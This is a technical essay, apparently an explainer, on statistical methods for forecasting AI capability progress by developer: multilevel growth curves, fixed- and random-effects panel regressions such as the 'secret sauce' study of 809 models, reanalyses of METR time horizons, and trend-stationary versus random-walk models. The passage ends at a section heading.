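Each AI model belongs to one developer, so models are *nested* in developers. Benchmarks are *crossed* with developers, because the same benchmark tests models from many developers. The random effect $w_m$ is how far a model lies from its developer's line across all benchmarks, and $d_b$ is how easy a benchmark is. The term $g_{jb}$ allows a developer's models to do unusually well on one benchmark, as Claude models do on some coding tests. Without this term, a developer that reports more of the tests its models do unusually well on over time would appear to progress faster than it does.

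*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a crossed structure of this kind on 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and take several steps). The 1,117 tasks are nested in nine benchmarks, and random effects account for some models being better suited to particular benchmarks or scaffolds. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues describe the UK AI Security Institute's general framework for such data in *HiBayES*. Both are designed to estimate and compare capabilities, and adding the developers' trends would be a modest extension.

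The equations so far treat a developer's errors as independent, but successive releases often share a base model or a training method. The analyst can let the correlation between two errors decrease with the time between the releases, which works even when releases are unevenly spaced. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 for releases half a year apart. If a developer's last release was 3 points above the developer's trend line, the best forecast for a release half a year later is 1.5 points above the line.

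Autocorrelation also reduces how much information frequent releases add about the slope. If errors were independent, going from five releases to nine over the same two years in the invented example would lower the sampling variance of the slope from 1.6 to 1.1. If errors correlate at 0.5 over half a year, the variance of a slope fitted by ordinary least squares is about 2 with either five or nine releases. An analyst who ignores this would give too much weight to a developer that ships many small updates.

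*Latent growth modelling* is a similar approach that treats a unit's level and slope as two unobserved factors behind its repeated scores. With measurements at years 0, 1, 2 and 3, the level contributes to every score with a weight of 1, and the slope contributes with weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3. For a linear trend on a common schedule, the result can be identical to the two-level model. Psychologists like the approach because they can estimate some of the weights, so that the data determine the shape of growth, and because it can include several tests of one ability at each date. Its usual form is fitted to the covariances between occasions, so it needs many units measured at the same dates. Four occasions have ten distinct variances and covariances, and three developers are far too few to estimate them. No published study seems to have fitted a latent growth model to AI developers.

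### Five to ten developers

The weight formula depends on $\tau_b$, and a small panel contains little information about it. Even if an analyst knew the true slopes of five developers and their standard deviation was 3, the 95% confidence interval for $\tau_b$ would run from 1.8 to 8.6. The developer with two releases and a slope of 24 would have a pooled slope of 15.8 if $\tau_b$ were 1.8 and 21.3 if it were 8.6. With ten developers and the same standard deviation, the interval would run from 2.1 to 5.5.

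Sampling error in the estimated slopes makes this worse. With five developers, $\tau_b=3$, and a standard error of 3 on each slope, restricted maximum likelihood estimates $\tau_b$ as exactly zero about a quarter of the time. The model would then give every developer the same slope, even though the true slopes vary as much as the measurement error.

Adding releases from the same developers does little to make the estimate of the average slope more precise. With five developers and five releases each, the standard error is 1.46 points a year. Nine releases each would lower it to 1.42, assuming independent errors, while ten developers with five releases each would lower it to 1.03. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 20 groups for studying how slopes differ between groups, though fewer can be enough for estimating an average.

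A Bayesian prior prevents an estimate of zero for $\tau_b$, but with five developers it also strongly influences the estimate. An analyst should report the forecast under several priors, such as one that puts $\tau_b$ near 2 and another that puts it near 6.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes a related problem in splitting the ECI into four skills. Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks was filled, and repeated runs of the model settled on different sets of skills. Adding a prior ordering of human groups by ability did not fix this. The researchers then added a prior expectation that each release in a product line improves on the previous one, by more if more time has passed. All the runs then agreed on the four skills, and predictions of held-out scores improved.

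However, four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently, so the forecast dates for AI overtaking those groups shifted by months to years. Recent AI models' scores on one of the four skills, which is measured mainly by older question-answering tests, came mostly from the prior. The researchers were right to leave that skill out of their forecasts, because a trend fitted to it would largely have reproduced the improvement they had assumed.

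### Whether developers belong to one distribution

Partial pooling treats developers as *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any scores, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher slope from one than another. The few frontier companies are not a random sample from a larger population, and an analyst who knows that one has ten times another's compute would not give both the same forecast.

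One reply is that the distribution is only a device for describing variation. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) state that the groups in their model are not a probability sample, and they interpret their measures of uncertainty as conditional on the fitted model. This defence is fair when the aim is to summarise the groups in the data, but it is weaker for a forecast about a new developer, which assumes that the developer resembles the others.

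A more practical reply puts what the analyst knows into level 2:

$$b_j=b+\gamma z_j+v_j.$$

Here $z_j$ is a characteristic of the developer, such as the logarithm of its compute, and $\gamma$ is the change in slope that goes with it. Each slope then moves toward the average for similar developers. Suppose a leader has four evenly spaced releases in one year and a slope of 21. Under the earlier assumptions, that slope gets a weight of 0.56, and the pooled slope is 18.3. If developers with as much compute have an average slope of 19, and slopes vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2, the leader's pooled slope becomes 19.7. But the analyst must also estimate $\gamma$, and five developers leave only three degrees of freedom after one predictor, so almost any characteristic of the leader can seem to explain its lead.

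Even a real leader's estimated slope should move somewhat toward the average, because the developer with the highest measured slope probably also had favourable errors. But a normal distribution treats very unusual developers as almost impossible, so it can pull their estimates too far toward the average. A Student-t distribution has heavier tails and pulls them in less. If the leader's measured slope were 30, the normal model would estimate 23.3, while a t-distribution with the same scale and four degrees of freedom would put the most probable slope at 27.7. For a developer with a measured slope of 18, the estimates are nearly the same, at 16.7 and 16.5 respectively.

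*Discrete Sequential Barycenter Arrays* (2025) applies a flexible distribution of ability to pupils' answers from Chile's 2004 SIMCE mathematics test. The estimated distribution is asymmetric and has heavier tails than a normal one, and using it reduces the excessive shrinkage of extreme pupils' ability estimates toward the mean. A panel of five developers, unlike a large sample of pupils, is too small to estimate the shape of a tail, so the analyst has to choose one and show how much the forecast depends on it.

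Developers also enter and leave the panel for reasons related to their performance. Maximum likelihood can handle departures that depend on scores already in the data, if the model is otherwise correct and the departed developers' scores stay in the panel. It can't correct for weak models that developers test privately and cancel, or for an analyst's decision to drop companies that gave up. Suppose developers' true slopes average 15 with a standard deviation of 3, and only developers with slopes above 13 survive. The survivors' slopes average 16.3 with a standard deviation of 2.2. An analyst who sees only the survivors would overestimate how fast newcomers will improve and be too confident in the forecast.

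### What researchers have fitted to AI data

Several published models have the right parts, though they group AI models differently or use another predictor in place of calendar time. The closest in statistical form is that of Cai and colleagues. Their groups are model families, such as Llama 3, whose members share an architecture and training procedure, and they count fine-tuned versions as separate families. The data are scores for 285 AI models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Each model has four skills, and its vector of skills is

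$$\theta_i=\alpha_l+\beta^{\mathsf T}x_i,$$

where $x_i$ contains the logarithm of the model's size, the logarithm of the amount of training data, and the product of the two. The family effect $\alpha_l$ is a random effect from a normal distribution, and the slopes $\beta$ are the same for all families. With 1.7 models per family on average, the data could hardly support separate slopes. Replacing size and training data with release date, and families with developers, would turn this into a growth curve model with random levels and a common slope.

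Cai and colleagues also describe a method for computing prediction intervals that would work for growth curves. The computer draws a plausible set of population values, then a family effect consistent with the family's existing scores, and finally a score for the new model. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the simulated scores form the interval. The formal guarantees depend on having many families, which is a reasonable assumption with 170 families but not with five developers.

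In *Sloth*, an earlier model, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) treated each family's level as a separate constant, or fixed effect, the subject of the next section. They used 30 families and the same 12 benchmarks, again with common slopes. They hid all but the smallest model of a family and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth's errors were competitive with, and often lower than, those of simpler formulas, including ones based on training compute alone. The results were similar when the two smallest models were visible, which made it possible to fit a separate slope for each family. This supports sharing slopes when data are sparse. Sloth usually needs at least one model from a family, because it can't estimate the family's constant without data. A random effect has a distribution, so it gives a forecast for a new family, although a wide one.

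*AI Cartography* (2026) includes random slopes that let the effect of model size on benchmark scores vary by architecture, benchmark, contributor and deployment, because an average slope alone doesn't show how reliable a scaling law is. The predictor is size rather than time, so these slopes are not rates of progress.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a single Bayesian model that estimates abilities, task difficulties and the trend over release dates together, rather than in METR's two steps. Each task's difficulty varies around a linear function of the logarithm of human time. Under a linear trend, the doubling time is 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). Three other trend shapes fit about equally well. The linear trend reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the quadratic trend reaches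 it in November 2027.

The random effects for tasks matter a great deal at higher success rates. METR's original 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 15 minutes. Moss's model gives 21 minutes if the task is of average difficulty for its length, and 0.8 minutes if it is a random task of that length. The second figure is lower because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. With a linear trend, the choice between these definitions moves the date of a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030.

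The short horizons are the least secure part of the analysis. A statistician who works with METR replied that many task lengths are experts' estimates rather than timings of people who did the task. Errors in those estimates inflate the apparent scatter in difficulty. The statistician's Bayesian model, which treats the two kinds of task separately, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. Moss also treated human times as exact, and acknowledges that this makes the intervals too narrow. In a follow-up, Tomas Korenblit modelled the human times and found that a Student-t distribution fitted their scatter better than a log-normal one. Korenblit also tried a trend with a bend in early 2024, which fitted about as well as a straight one.

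Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that task difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. They used results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks from 79 task families. Their fullest model has random effects for tasks and task families, and replaces the straight line with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible model predicted results on left-out task families better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, mostly because it gave better estimates for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

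This matters when fitting growth curves to horizons, because a developer's progress would seem to speed up while its models passed through the flat region. Using the ability scores from the same statistical model avoids the problem, since they aren't converted into minutes. After rescaling, those scores nearly match METR's original log horizons, so a trend in the original values approximates a trend in ability well. Nguyen and Fithian did not use release dates in the fit, so the growth they plot does not result from assuming a trend.

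Neither of these reanalyses includes a developer level. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that its author had not yet explored Bayesian models thoroughly, and reports the author's guess that more complex models would probably not move the results outside the existing confidence intervals. Even if that holds for the horizons of individual AI models, it provides little evidence about differences between developers.

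*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) analyzes the risk that AI models state when asked, using release date as a predictor and a random intercept for each developer. It compares 119 older AI models with 122 newer ones, but does not measure their capability. The analysis also lets the spread of the answers change with time. The precision of the distribution, which is higher when answers lie closer together, rises by a factor of 2.4 a year. A capability model could let its spread change in the same way if releases become more or less predictable.

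No published work seems to fit capability scores with a random slope over time for each developer. In the invented example, if the true slopes of 20 developers were known and had a standard deviation of 3, the interval for $\tau_b$ would run from 2.3 to 4.4. The pooled slope of the developer with two releases would then lie between 16.3 and 18.4, which is narrow enough to be useful. The example suggests that each developer would need about five releases over two years, all scored in one edition of the index. Only a few companies compete at the frontier, so a panel of 20 would consist mostly of developers well behind it, and their slopes may be a poor guide to those of the leaders.

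## Panel regression and the differences between developers

Multilevel growth curves treat developers' levels as random draws, and the basic form assumes these draws are unrelated to the predictors. This assumption is usually acceptable when the only predictor is calendar time. It is much less plausible for training compute, because developers choose how much to buy, and those with the best methods may also have the most money. Agricultural economists faced the same problem with farms, since good managers get more out of the same land and may also farm more of it. In 1961 Yair Mundlak gave each farm its own constant so that differences in management would not distort estimates of productivity. Panel regressions differ in how they handle such constants.

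### What each regression subtracts

Let $y_{ij}$ be the logit of the benchmark score of developer $j$'s model $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be the base-10 logarithm of its training compute. The starting point is

$$y_{ij}=a_j+\beta x_{ij}+e_{ij}.$$

The slope $\beta$ is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The level $a_j$ measures how well developer $j$'s models perform for the compute they use.

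*Pooled regression* gives every developer the same level. It subtracts the overall averages from the scores and compute figures, then fits one line to what is left. Differences between developers go into the error term, so the slope is correct only if developers with better methods don't systematically use more or less compute.

*Fixed-effects regression* estimates a separate level for each developer, which is equivalent to subtracting each developer's own averages:

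$$y_{ij}-\bar y_j=\beta(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)+(e_{ij}-\bar e_j).$$

The level $a_j$ has dropped out, so its correlation with compute no longer biases the slope, which now comes entirely from comparing models by the same developer.

*Random-effects regression* subtracts only a fraction of each developer's averages,

$$\lambda_j=1-\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n_j\tau^2}},$$

where $n_j$ is the developer's number of models, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the levels. This is partial pooling of the levels. It shares the pooled regression's assumption that levels are unrelated to compute, and is more precise than fixed effects if the assumption holds.

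Suppose developer A trains models with $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ operations and developer B with $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$. Ten times more compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds for either developer, and B's better methods add another 1. The four models have logits of −2.0, −1.2, 0.6 and 1.4, or scores of 12%, 23%, 65% and 80%. With $\sigma$ and $\tau$ both set to 0.5, the regressions give these slopes:

| Regression | Share of developer's averages subtracted | Estimated slope |
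|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0% | 1.20 |
| Random effects | 42% | 1.09 |
| Fixed effects | 100% | 0.80 |

Only the fixed-effects regression recovers the true effect of compute. If developer A plans to train a model with ten times more compute, the forecast should use the fixed-effects estimate of 0.8. But if an unknown company announces a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, the pooled line may forecast better, because in these data a large compute budget is also a sign of good methods.

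Fixed effects also has drawbacks. In the example, it discards the 80% of the variation in compute that lies between the two developers, and the slope estimated from the rest is more sensitive to errors in the compute figures. If those figures were typically off by a factor of two, then in a large panel with the same pattern the errors would lower the fixed-effects slope from 0.80 to 0.68, but the pooled slope only from 1.20 to 1.12.

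Subtracting each developer's averages removes only the differences between developers that stay constant. If a developer improves its methods while it scales up, the fixed effects estimate attributes the gains from both to compute. The method also assumes that the error for one release doesn't affect the compute used for later ones, which fails when a surprisingly good model attracts the money for a bigger successor.

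### Testing whether levels and compute are related

If levels are unrelated to compute, fixed and random effects estimate the same slope and should differ only by chance. The Hausman test, named after the economist Jerry Hausman, compares the two:

$$H=\frac{(\hat\beta_{FE}-\hat\beta_{RE})^2}{s_{FE}^2-s_{RE}^2}.$$

Here $s_{FE}$ and $s_{RE}$ are the standard errors of the slopes. With one predictor, $H$ exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if the developer effects are unrelated to the predictor. Suppose the slopes are 0.80 and 1.09, as in the table, with standard errors of 0.20 and 0.12. Then $H$ is 3.3, so the test does not reject random effects, even though the random-effects slope is more than a third too high. In a small panel, passing this test is therefore only weak evidence that the random-effects slope is reliable.

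Mundlak later proposed a more informative alternative, which adds each developer's average compute to the random-effects model:

$$y_{ij}=a+\beta x_{ij}+\gamma\bar x_j+u_j+e_{ij}.$$

The estimate of $\beta$ is now identical to the fixed-effects slope. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the difference between the slope across developers' averages and the slope within developers, which is $1.3-0.8=0.5$ in the example. Testing whether $\gamma$ is zero serves the same purpose as the Hausman test, and it still works when a developer's errors are correlated. The model can also forecast for a new developer, because $\gamma$ adjusts the expected level for the developer's average compute. With five developers, though, the estimate of $\gamma$ depends on only five averages.

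### Why period effects give no forecast

Methods also improve for everyone as researchers publish what they find. An analyst can allow for this by adding a constant $\delta_t$ for each quarter or year, called a period effect. It captures whatever raised all developers' scores in that period, without assuming that progress follows a line or any other shape. The estimate of the slope $\beta$ then depends on differences in compute that neither the developer nor the period accounts for. If every developer released one model per period and all scaled up at the same pace, $\beta$ could not be estimated.

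This flexibility is useful for describing the past, but the regression cannot estimate $\delta_t$ for a period without data. A forecaster has to hold the last value constant, extend a trend through the earlier values, or let the value drift at random. The forecast of shared progress therefore depends on this choice as well as on the regression's estimates for past periods.

### A regression on 809 models

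Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this design to AI developers. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and left out reasoning models. Most of the data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, ran until March 2025. The researchers added closed models from other sources. They calculated training compute as six times the number of a model's parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Their regression is

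$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta\log_{10}c_i+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is the logit of model $i$'s MMLU-Pro score after a correction for guessing, and $c_i$ is its training compute. There are three periods of 9 to 12 months. The developer effect $\nu_j$ is what the title calls "secret sauce", and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains for the individual model.

The slope is 0.789, with a standard error of 0.192, so ten times more compute would take a model from 50% to 69%.

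Ten major developers each have their own constant. The researchers sort all others into three groups by average compute, and each group shares one constant. Only 122 of the 809 models come from these ten developers, so for most of the sample the method is closer to pooled regression than to fixed effects. The slope for those 122 models alone is 0.885, which suggests that the grouping didn't distort the full-sample slope much. The 809 models provide less information about compute than their number suggests, because many are fine-tuned variants. On the leaderboard, 770 models derive from 211 base models.

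Mertens and colleagues divide up the variance using a Shapley decomposition, which adds the predictors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. In the full sample, compute accounts for 32% of the variance. Developers and periods together account for about 21%, most of it from developers, and the other 47% is scatter between individual models. Among the major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. Across the full sample and three subsamples, developer effects account for 14% to 34% of the variance and shared progress for 3% to 10%.

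Even rapid progress over time would account for only a small share of the variance in this sample, because the sample spans just two and a half years and its models differ widely in compute. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th.

### Converting effects into compute

A *compute factor* restates an effect as the amount of extra compute that would raise the score equally. If better methods add $\delta$ to the log-odds, the equivalent multiple $M$ of compute satisfies

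$$\beta\log_{10}(Mc)=\beta\log_{10}c+\delta.$$

The term $\beta\log_{10}c$ cancels, leaving $\beta\log_{10}M=\delta$ and therefore

$$M=10^{\delta/\beta}=10^{\delta/0.789}.$$

For the last period, $\delta$ is 0.692 and $M$ is $10^{0.877}$, or 7.5, which matches the published figure. Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives 60.7 rather than the published 60.5 because the coefficients are rounded. The table applies the formula to the two period effects and some developer effects. Period effects are relative to the first period, and developer effects are relative to the group of small developers.

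| Effect | Log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to June 2024 | 0.702 | 0.182 | 7.8 |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | 0.692 | 0.128 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13.4 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.7 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61.6 |

The standard errors for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are almost as large as the effects. Even if we treat the slope of 0.789 as exact, the 95% interval for OpenAI's compute factor runs from 0.2 to about 550. The standard errors are probably this large mainly because these companies' models use far more compute than the small developers' models. If the gap is 3.5 orders of magnitude, an error of 0.192 in the slope shifts a company's estimated effect by 0.67. The three companies share this error, so comparisons among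 them may be more precise than the table suggests.

Microsoft's standard error, by contrast, is too small. Mertens and colleagues cluster their standard errors by developer, which allows for correlated errors within a company. But when a developer has its own constant, its residuals average exactly zero, so clustering misses the uncertainty from the scatter among that developer's models. If Microsoft had ten models with a scatter of 0.5 in log-odds, that scatter alone would contribute a standard error of 0.16, about twice the published figure.

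The large factors may also partly reflect what developers gain from other models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of training on synthetic data, text that other models generate. Nvidia made its Minitron models by shrinking a larger one. The compute used to train the larger models doesn't count toward the smaller ones, which makes the smaller models' developers look more efficient. A company at the frontier can't easily get the same advantage, because no better model exists for it to learn from.

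Models from the same company also differ widely. After accounting for compute, period and developer, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. In log-odds the gap is $0.789\times\log_{10}41=1.27$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 if the residuals are normal. So even with the coefficients and the compute known exactly, a model with a predicted score of 50% would have a 95% interval from 27% to 73%.

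### What raised the top score

The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, at 30.2% after the correction for guessing. The best of the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 84.6%. In log-odds the increase is 2.5, which Mertens and colleagues divide as follows:

| Component | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Scaling | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |

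The scaling entry is the slope times the growth in compute. Compute grew from $10^{23.9}$ to $10^{27.6}$ operations, or 3.7 orders of magnitude, so the entry is $0.789\times3.7=2.9$. Scaling alone would account for more than the whole increase. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 did poorly for its compute compared with OpenAI's other models, while Llama 2 70B did well compared with Meta's.

A more widely quoted result is that scale explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, a figure that also appears in MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary by the researchers' own group. This figure refers to the level of a score rather than the increase. The published shares are 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, and the coefficients reproduce both if we count compute from about $10^{18}$ operations. That starting point is arbitrary because a logarithm has no natural zero, and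 counting from $10^{21}$ would give 62% and 84%. The share of the increase due to scale doesn't depend on the starting point, so it is the better guide to what scaling contributed.

GPT-4.5's estimated model effect depends on its training compute, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Mertens and colleagues took the inputs for large closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website whose *Models Table* lists estimates of models' size and training data. The resulting estimate of $10^{27.6}$ operations is about ten times Epoch's estimate of $3.8\times10^{26}$. With Epoch's number and the same coefficients, scaling contributes 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the model effect shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5. Much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency could therefore result from an error in one compute estimate.

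The result also depends on using one slope for all models. The regression for the ten major developers, split at their median compute, gives very different slopes:

| Sample | Models | Slope (standard error) | Last period's effect | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 | 2.2 |
| Major, below median compute | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 | 1.7 |
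| Major, above median compute | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 | 51 |

For the larger models, ten times more compute adds less than half as much as for the smaller ones. With the coefficients for the larger models, scaling contributes 1.7 of the 2.5 increase, shared progress 0.8, the company effect 0.7 and the model effect −0.7. Scaling is still the biggest component but no longer accounts for the whole increase. Diminishing returns or errors in the compute estimates could explain the lower slope. Such errors flatten a fitted line and are probably worst for large closed models.

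The last column shows how unstable compute factors are. The same period of shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.7 or by 51, depending on the sample. Part of the difference arises because the formula divides by the slope, so when the line is nearly flat, a modest gain in score converts to a very large increase in compute.

Methods matter more below the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with $10^{23.1}$ operations. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with $10^{21.4}$ operations, about a fiftieth as many. Using less compute lowered the log-odds by 1.4, while shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.8.

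### Using the regression to forecast

The period effects are the weakest part of the study for this purpose. They rise by 0.702 from the first period to the second and then fall by 0.010 in the third, so all of the estimated progress came before the third period. The data can't rule out further progress after the second period. If the errors of the two effects are independent, the upper end of the 95% interval is methods becoming 3.5 times as efficient between the second and third periods.

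The figures below extend the three effects to one year after the middle of the last period. If the last effect stays constant, methods would be 7.5 times as efficient as in the first period. A straight line from the first effect to the last gives 26 times, and a parabola through all three gives 0.56 times, which would make methods less efficient than in early 2023. The parabola's forecast is absurd, but the data give little reason to prefer the line to the constant.

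Forecasts for single developers can also be wrong because the regression gives each major developer its own constant but has no term for a developer that improves faster than the others. Suppose a developer's efficiency doubles every year relative to the rest of the industry. Its constant would reflect its relative efficiency at the middle of the sample, so a forecast for one year after the sample ends would be 0.53 log-odds too low. A model forecast to score 50% would score 63%. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few models to let these constants change over time, and note that the model effects absorb such changes.

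Separate slopes on compute would be just as hard to estimate because, as Maia Polo and colleagues point out, scaling studies often have only three to five models per family. Even a panel with enough releases to estimate them would need compute figures from the developers.

Excluding reasoning models matters most for forecasts of the frontier, because these models have set the records since late 2024. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them, including o1, because their data don't include the compute a model uses while answering. They report that adding the ten makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, although scale remains the largest factor. They also suggest that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth does. In February 2026, however, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought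 better data was the more likely explanation. A forecaster who used only the compute slope would have missed that improvement.

### How well the results hold up

Mertens and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a linear and quadratic trend in months. The developer effects stayed similar and the variance shares hardly changed. Two asymmetric alternatives to the logit also made little difference, as did adding IBM, Mistral or Tencent to the major developers.

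They also repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on LifeArchitect.ai. The top model of the last period is then DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%, and scaling contributes 1.5 log-odds, still the largest component. The table for this check wrongly gives the total increase as 2.5, the same as in the main analysis. The two scores imply about 1.8, and the listed components add up to 1.2. The check supports the claim that scaling matters most, but not any precise estimate of its share.

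These checks test whether the description of the sample depends on particular modelling choices. A forecaster would most want to see the regression fitted to the earlier periods and used to predict the scores in the last one, but none of the checks does this.

No one seems to have published a direct replication or rebuttal. The closest independent analysis is by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They model the 98th percentile of scores at a given level of compute as an S-curve in log compute. This suits forecasts of the best model better than a regression on average scores does.

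Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to one period's models and tested it on the next period's, three times between mid-2024 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. They then tested about 2,400 more open-weight models, released up to March 2026, and the older MMLU-Pro boundary still held. This fits the lack of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found between their second and third periods, and suggests that their finding was not just an artefact of their period effects. But the two studies are only partly independent, because both rely on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

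On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the boundary by contrast kept moving up, mainly for models with a lot of compute, and newer models exceeded it more often than expected. Mertens and colleagues also found faster shared progress on this benchmark, with a compute factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and a wider spread between models, 186-fold instead of 41-fold. A period effect from one benchmark is therefore a poor forecast for another.

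Whitfill (2025) makes a more basic criticism in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, arguing that estimates of progress are biased if developers' choice of compute depends on differences in their methods that the data don't record. Whitfill was criticizing an earlier study by Epoch researchers, which assumed that every developer had equally good methods. Epoch AI now calls that assumption "clearly false" and accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the study's estimate.

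Developer effects address part of this criticism, because they remove constant differences between the major developers. They don't remove the bias that arises if a company scales up when its methods improve. If a company's methods became twice as efficient each time it multiplied its compute by ten, the regression would overstate the compute slope by 30%, and an estimate of 0.789 would correspond to a true slope of 0.61. Distillation makes the regression understate the slope, because it gives small models unusually good scores.

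The compute factor also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training models with and without important innovations. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but their small-scale experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as compute grows. In one of their comparisons, as Epoch AI reports, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3\times10^{16}$.

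Mertens and colleagues tested for such a change by letting the compute slope differ by period. The slope rose from 0.642 in the first period to 0.802 in the last, but the increase of 0.160 has a standard error of 0.193. They conclude that there is no statistically meaningful shift, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. If the increase is real, the compute factor for shared progress is multiplied by 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute, so a figure such as 7.5 applies at only one scale.

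Controlled training runs avoid the problem of developers' choices, because the experimenter sets the compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With $10^{19}$ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A period effect would combine the two gains. But Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 40 million times as much compute as those runs, and the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gains could be quite different at that scale.

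## Trends that drift: unit roots and false relationships

The growth curves and regressions so far assume that a developer whose model beats its trend soon returns to that trend. Even the correlated errors in the growth curve model fade with time. But if a developer finds a better way to train models and uses it in everything it builds afterwards, the gain lasts. Later discoveries and setbacks add to or subtract from it, and the developer's scores drift away from any line fitted earlier. Whether these shocks fade or accumulate often has little effect on the best guess for the next two years, but a large effect on how wrong that guess could be.

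### Fixed lines and random walks

A series is *stationary* if its average, its spread and the correlation between values a given time apart all stay the same over time. Capability scores rise, so they aren't stationary, but their distances from a trend line might be. In that case the series is *trend-stationary*:

$$y_t=a+bt+e_t.$$

The error $e_t$ is stationary and, in the simplest case, independent from one quarter to the next. The alternative is a *random walk with drift*,

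$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t,$$

where each score is the previous one plus an average gain $\mu$ and a shock $n_t$. Every later score contains $n_t$, so nothing ever undoes it. Economists say that such a series has a unit root, because the coefficient on $y_{t-1}$ is exactly one.

Suppose an invented developer has one score for each of nine quarters, and an analyst wants to forecast its score eight quarters after the last, in quarter 17. If the series is trend-stationary, the analyst fits a line. It passes through the average score at the average date, quarter 5, so the forecast is $\bar y+\hat b\,(17-5)$. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma=2$, the average has variance $\sigma^2/9$. The slope has variance $\sigma^2/S$, where $S=\sum(t-5)^2=60$, and the forecast multiplies the slope's error by 12. The new score also has noise of its own. These errors are independent, so their variances add:

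$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{12^2}{60}\right)=4\times3.51=14.0.$$

The forecast's standard deviation is about 3.7 points.

For a random walk, the forecast is the last score plus eight times the average change. Nine scores give $m=8$ changes. If the shocks have a standard deviation of $K=2$, the average change has variance $K^2/m$, and looking $\tau=8$ quarters ahead multiplies it by $\tau^2$. The eight future shocks add another $\tau K^2$:

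$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)=4\,(8+8)=64.$$

The standard deviation is now 8.0 points, more than twice as large. Knowing the trend exactly would reduce the two standard deviations to 2.0 and 5.7 points. Half of the random walk's error variance comes from future shocks, so no amount of past data can remove it.

An analyst who mistakenly fits a line to a random walk loses little accuracy, since the forecast would typically miss by 8.5 points instead of 8.0. But the analyst would calculate a standard deviation of only 3.2 points for the forecast error, because the nine observations scatter by only about 1.7 points around the line. The scatter is small because the line has already been fitted to the drift.

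### The frontier series under both assumptions

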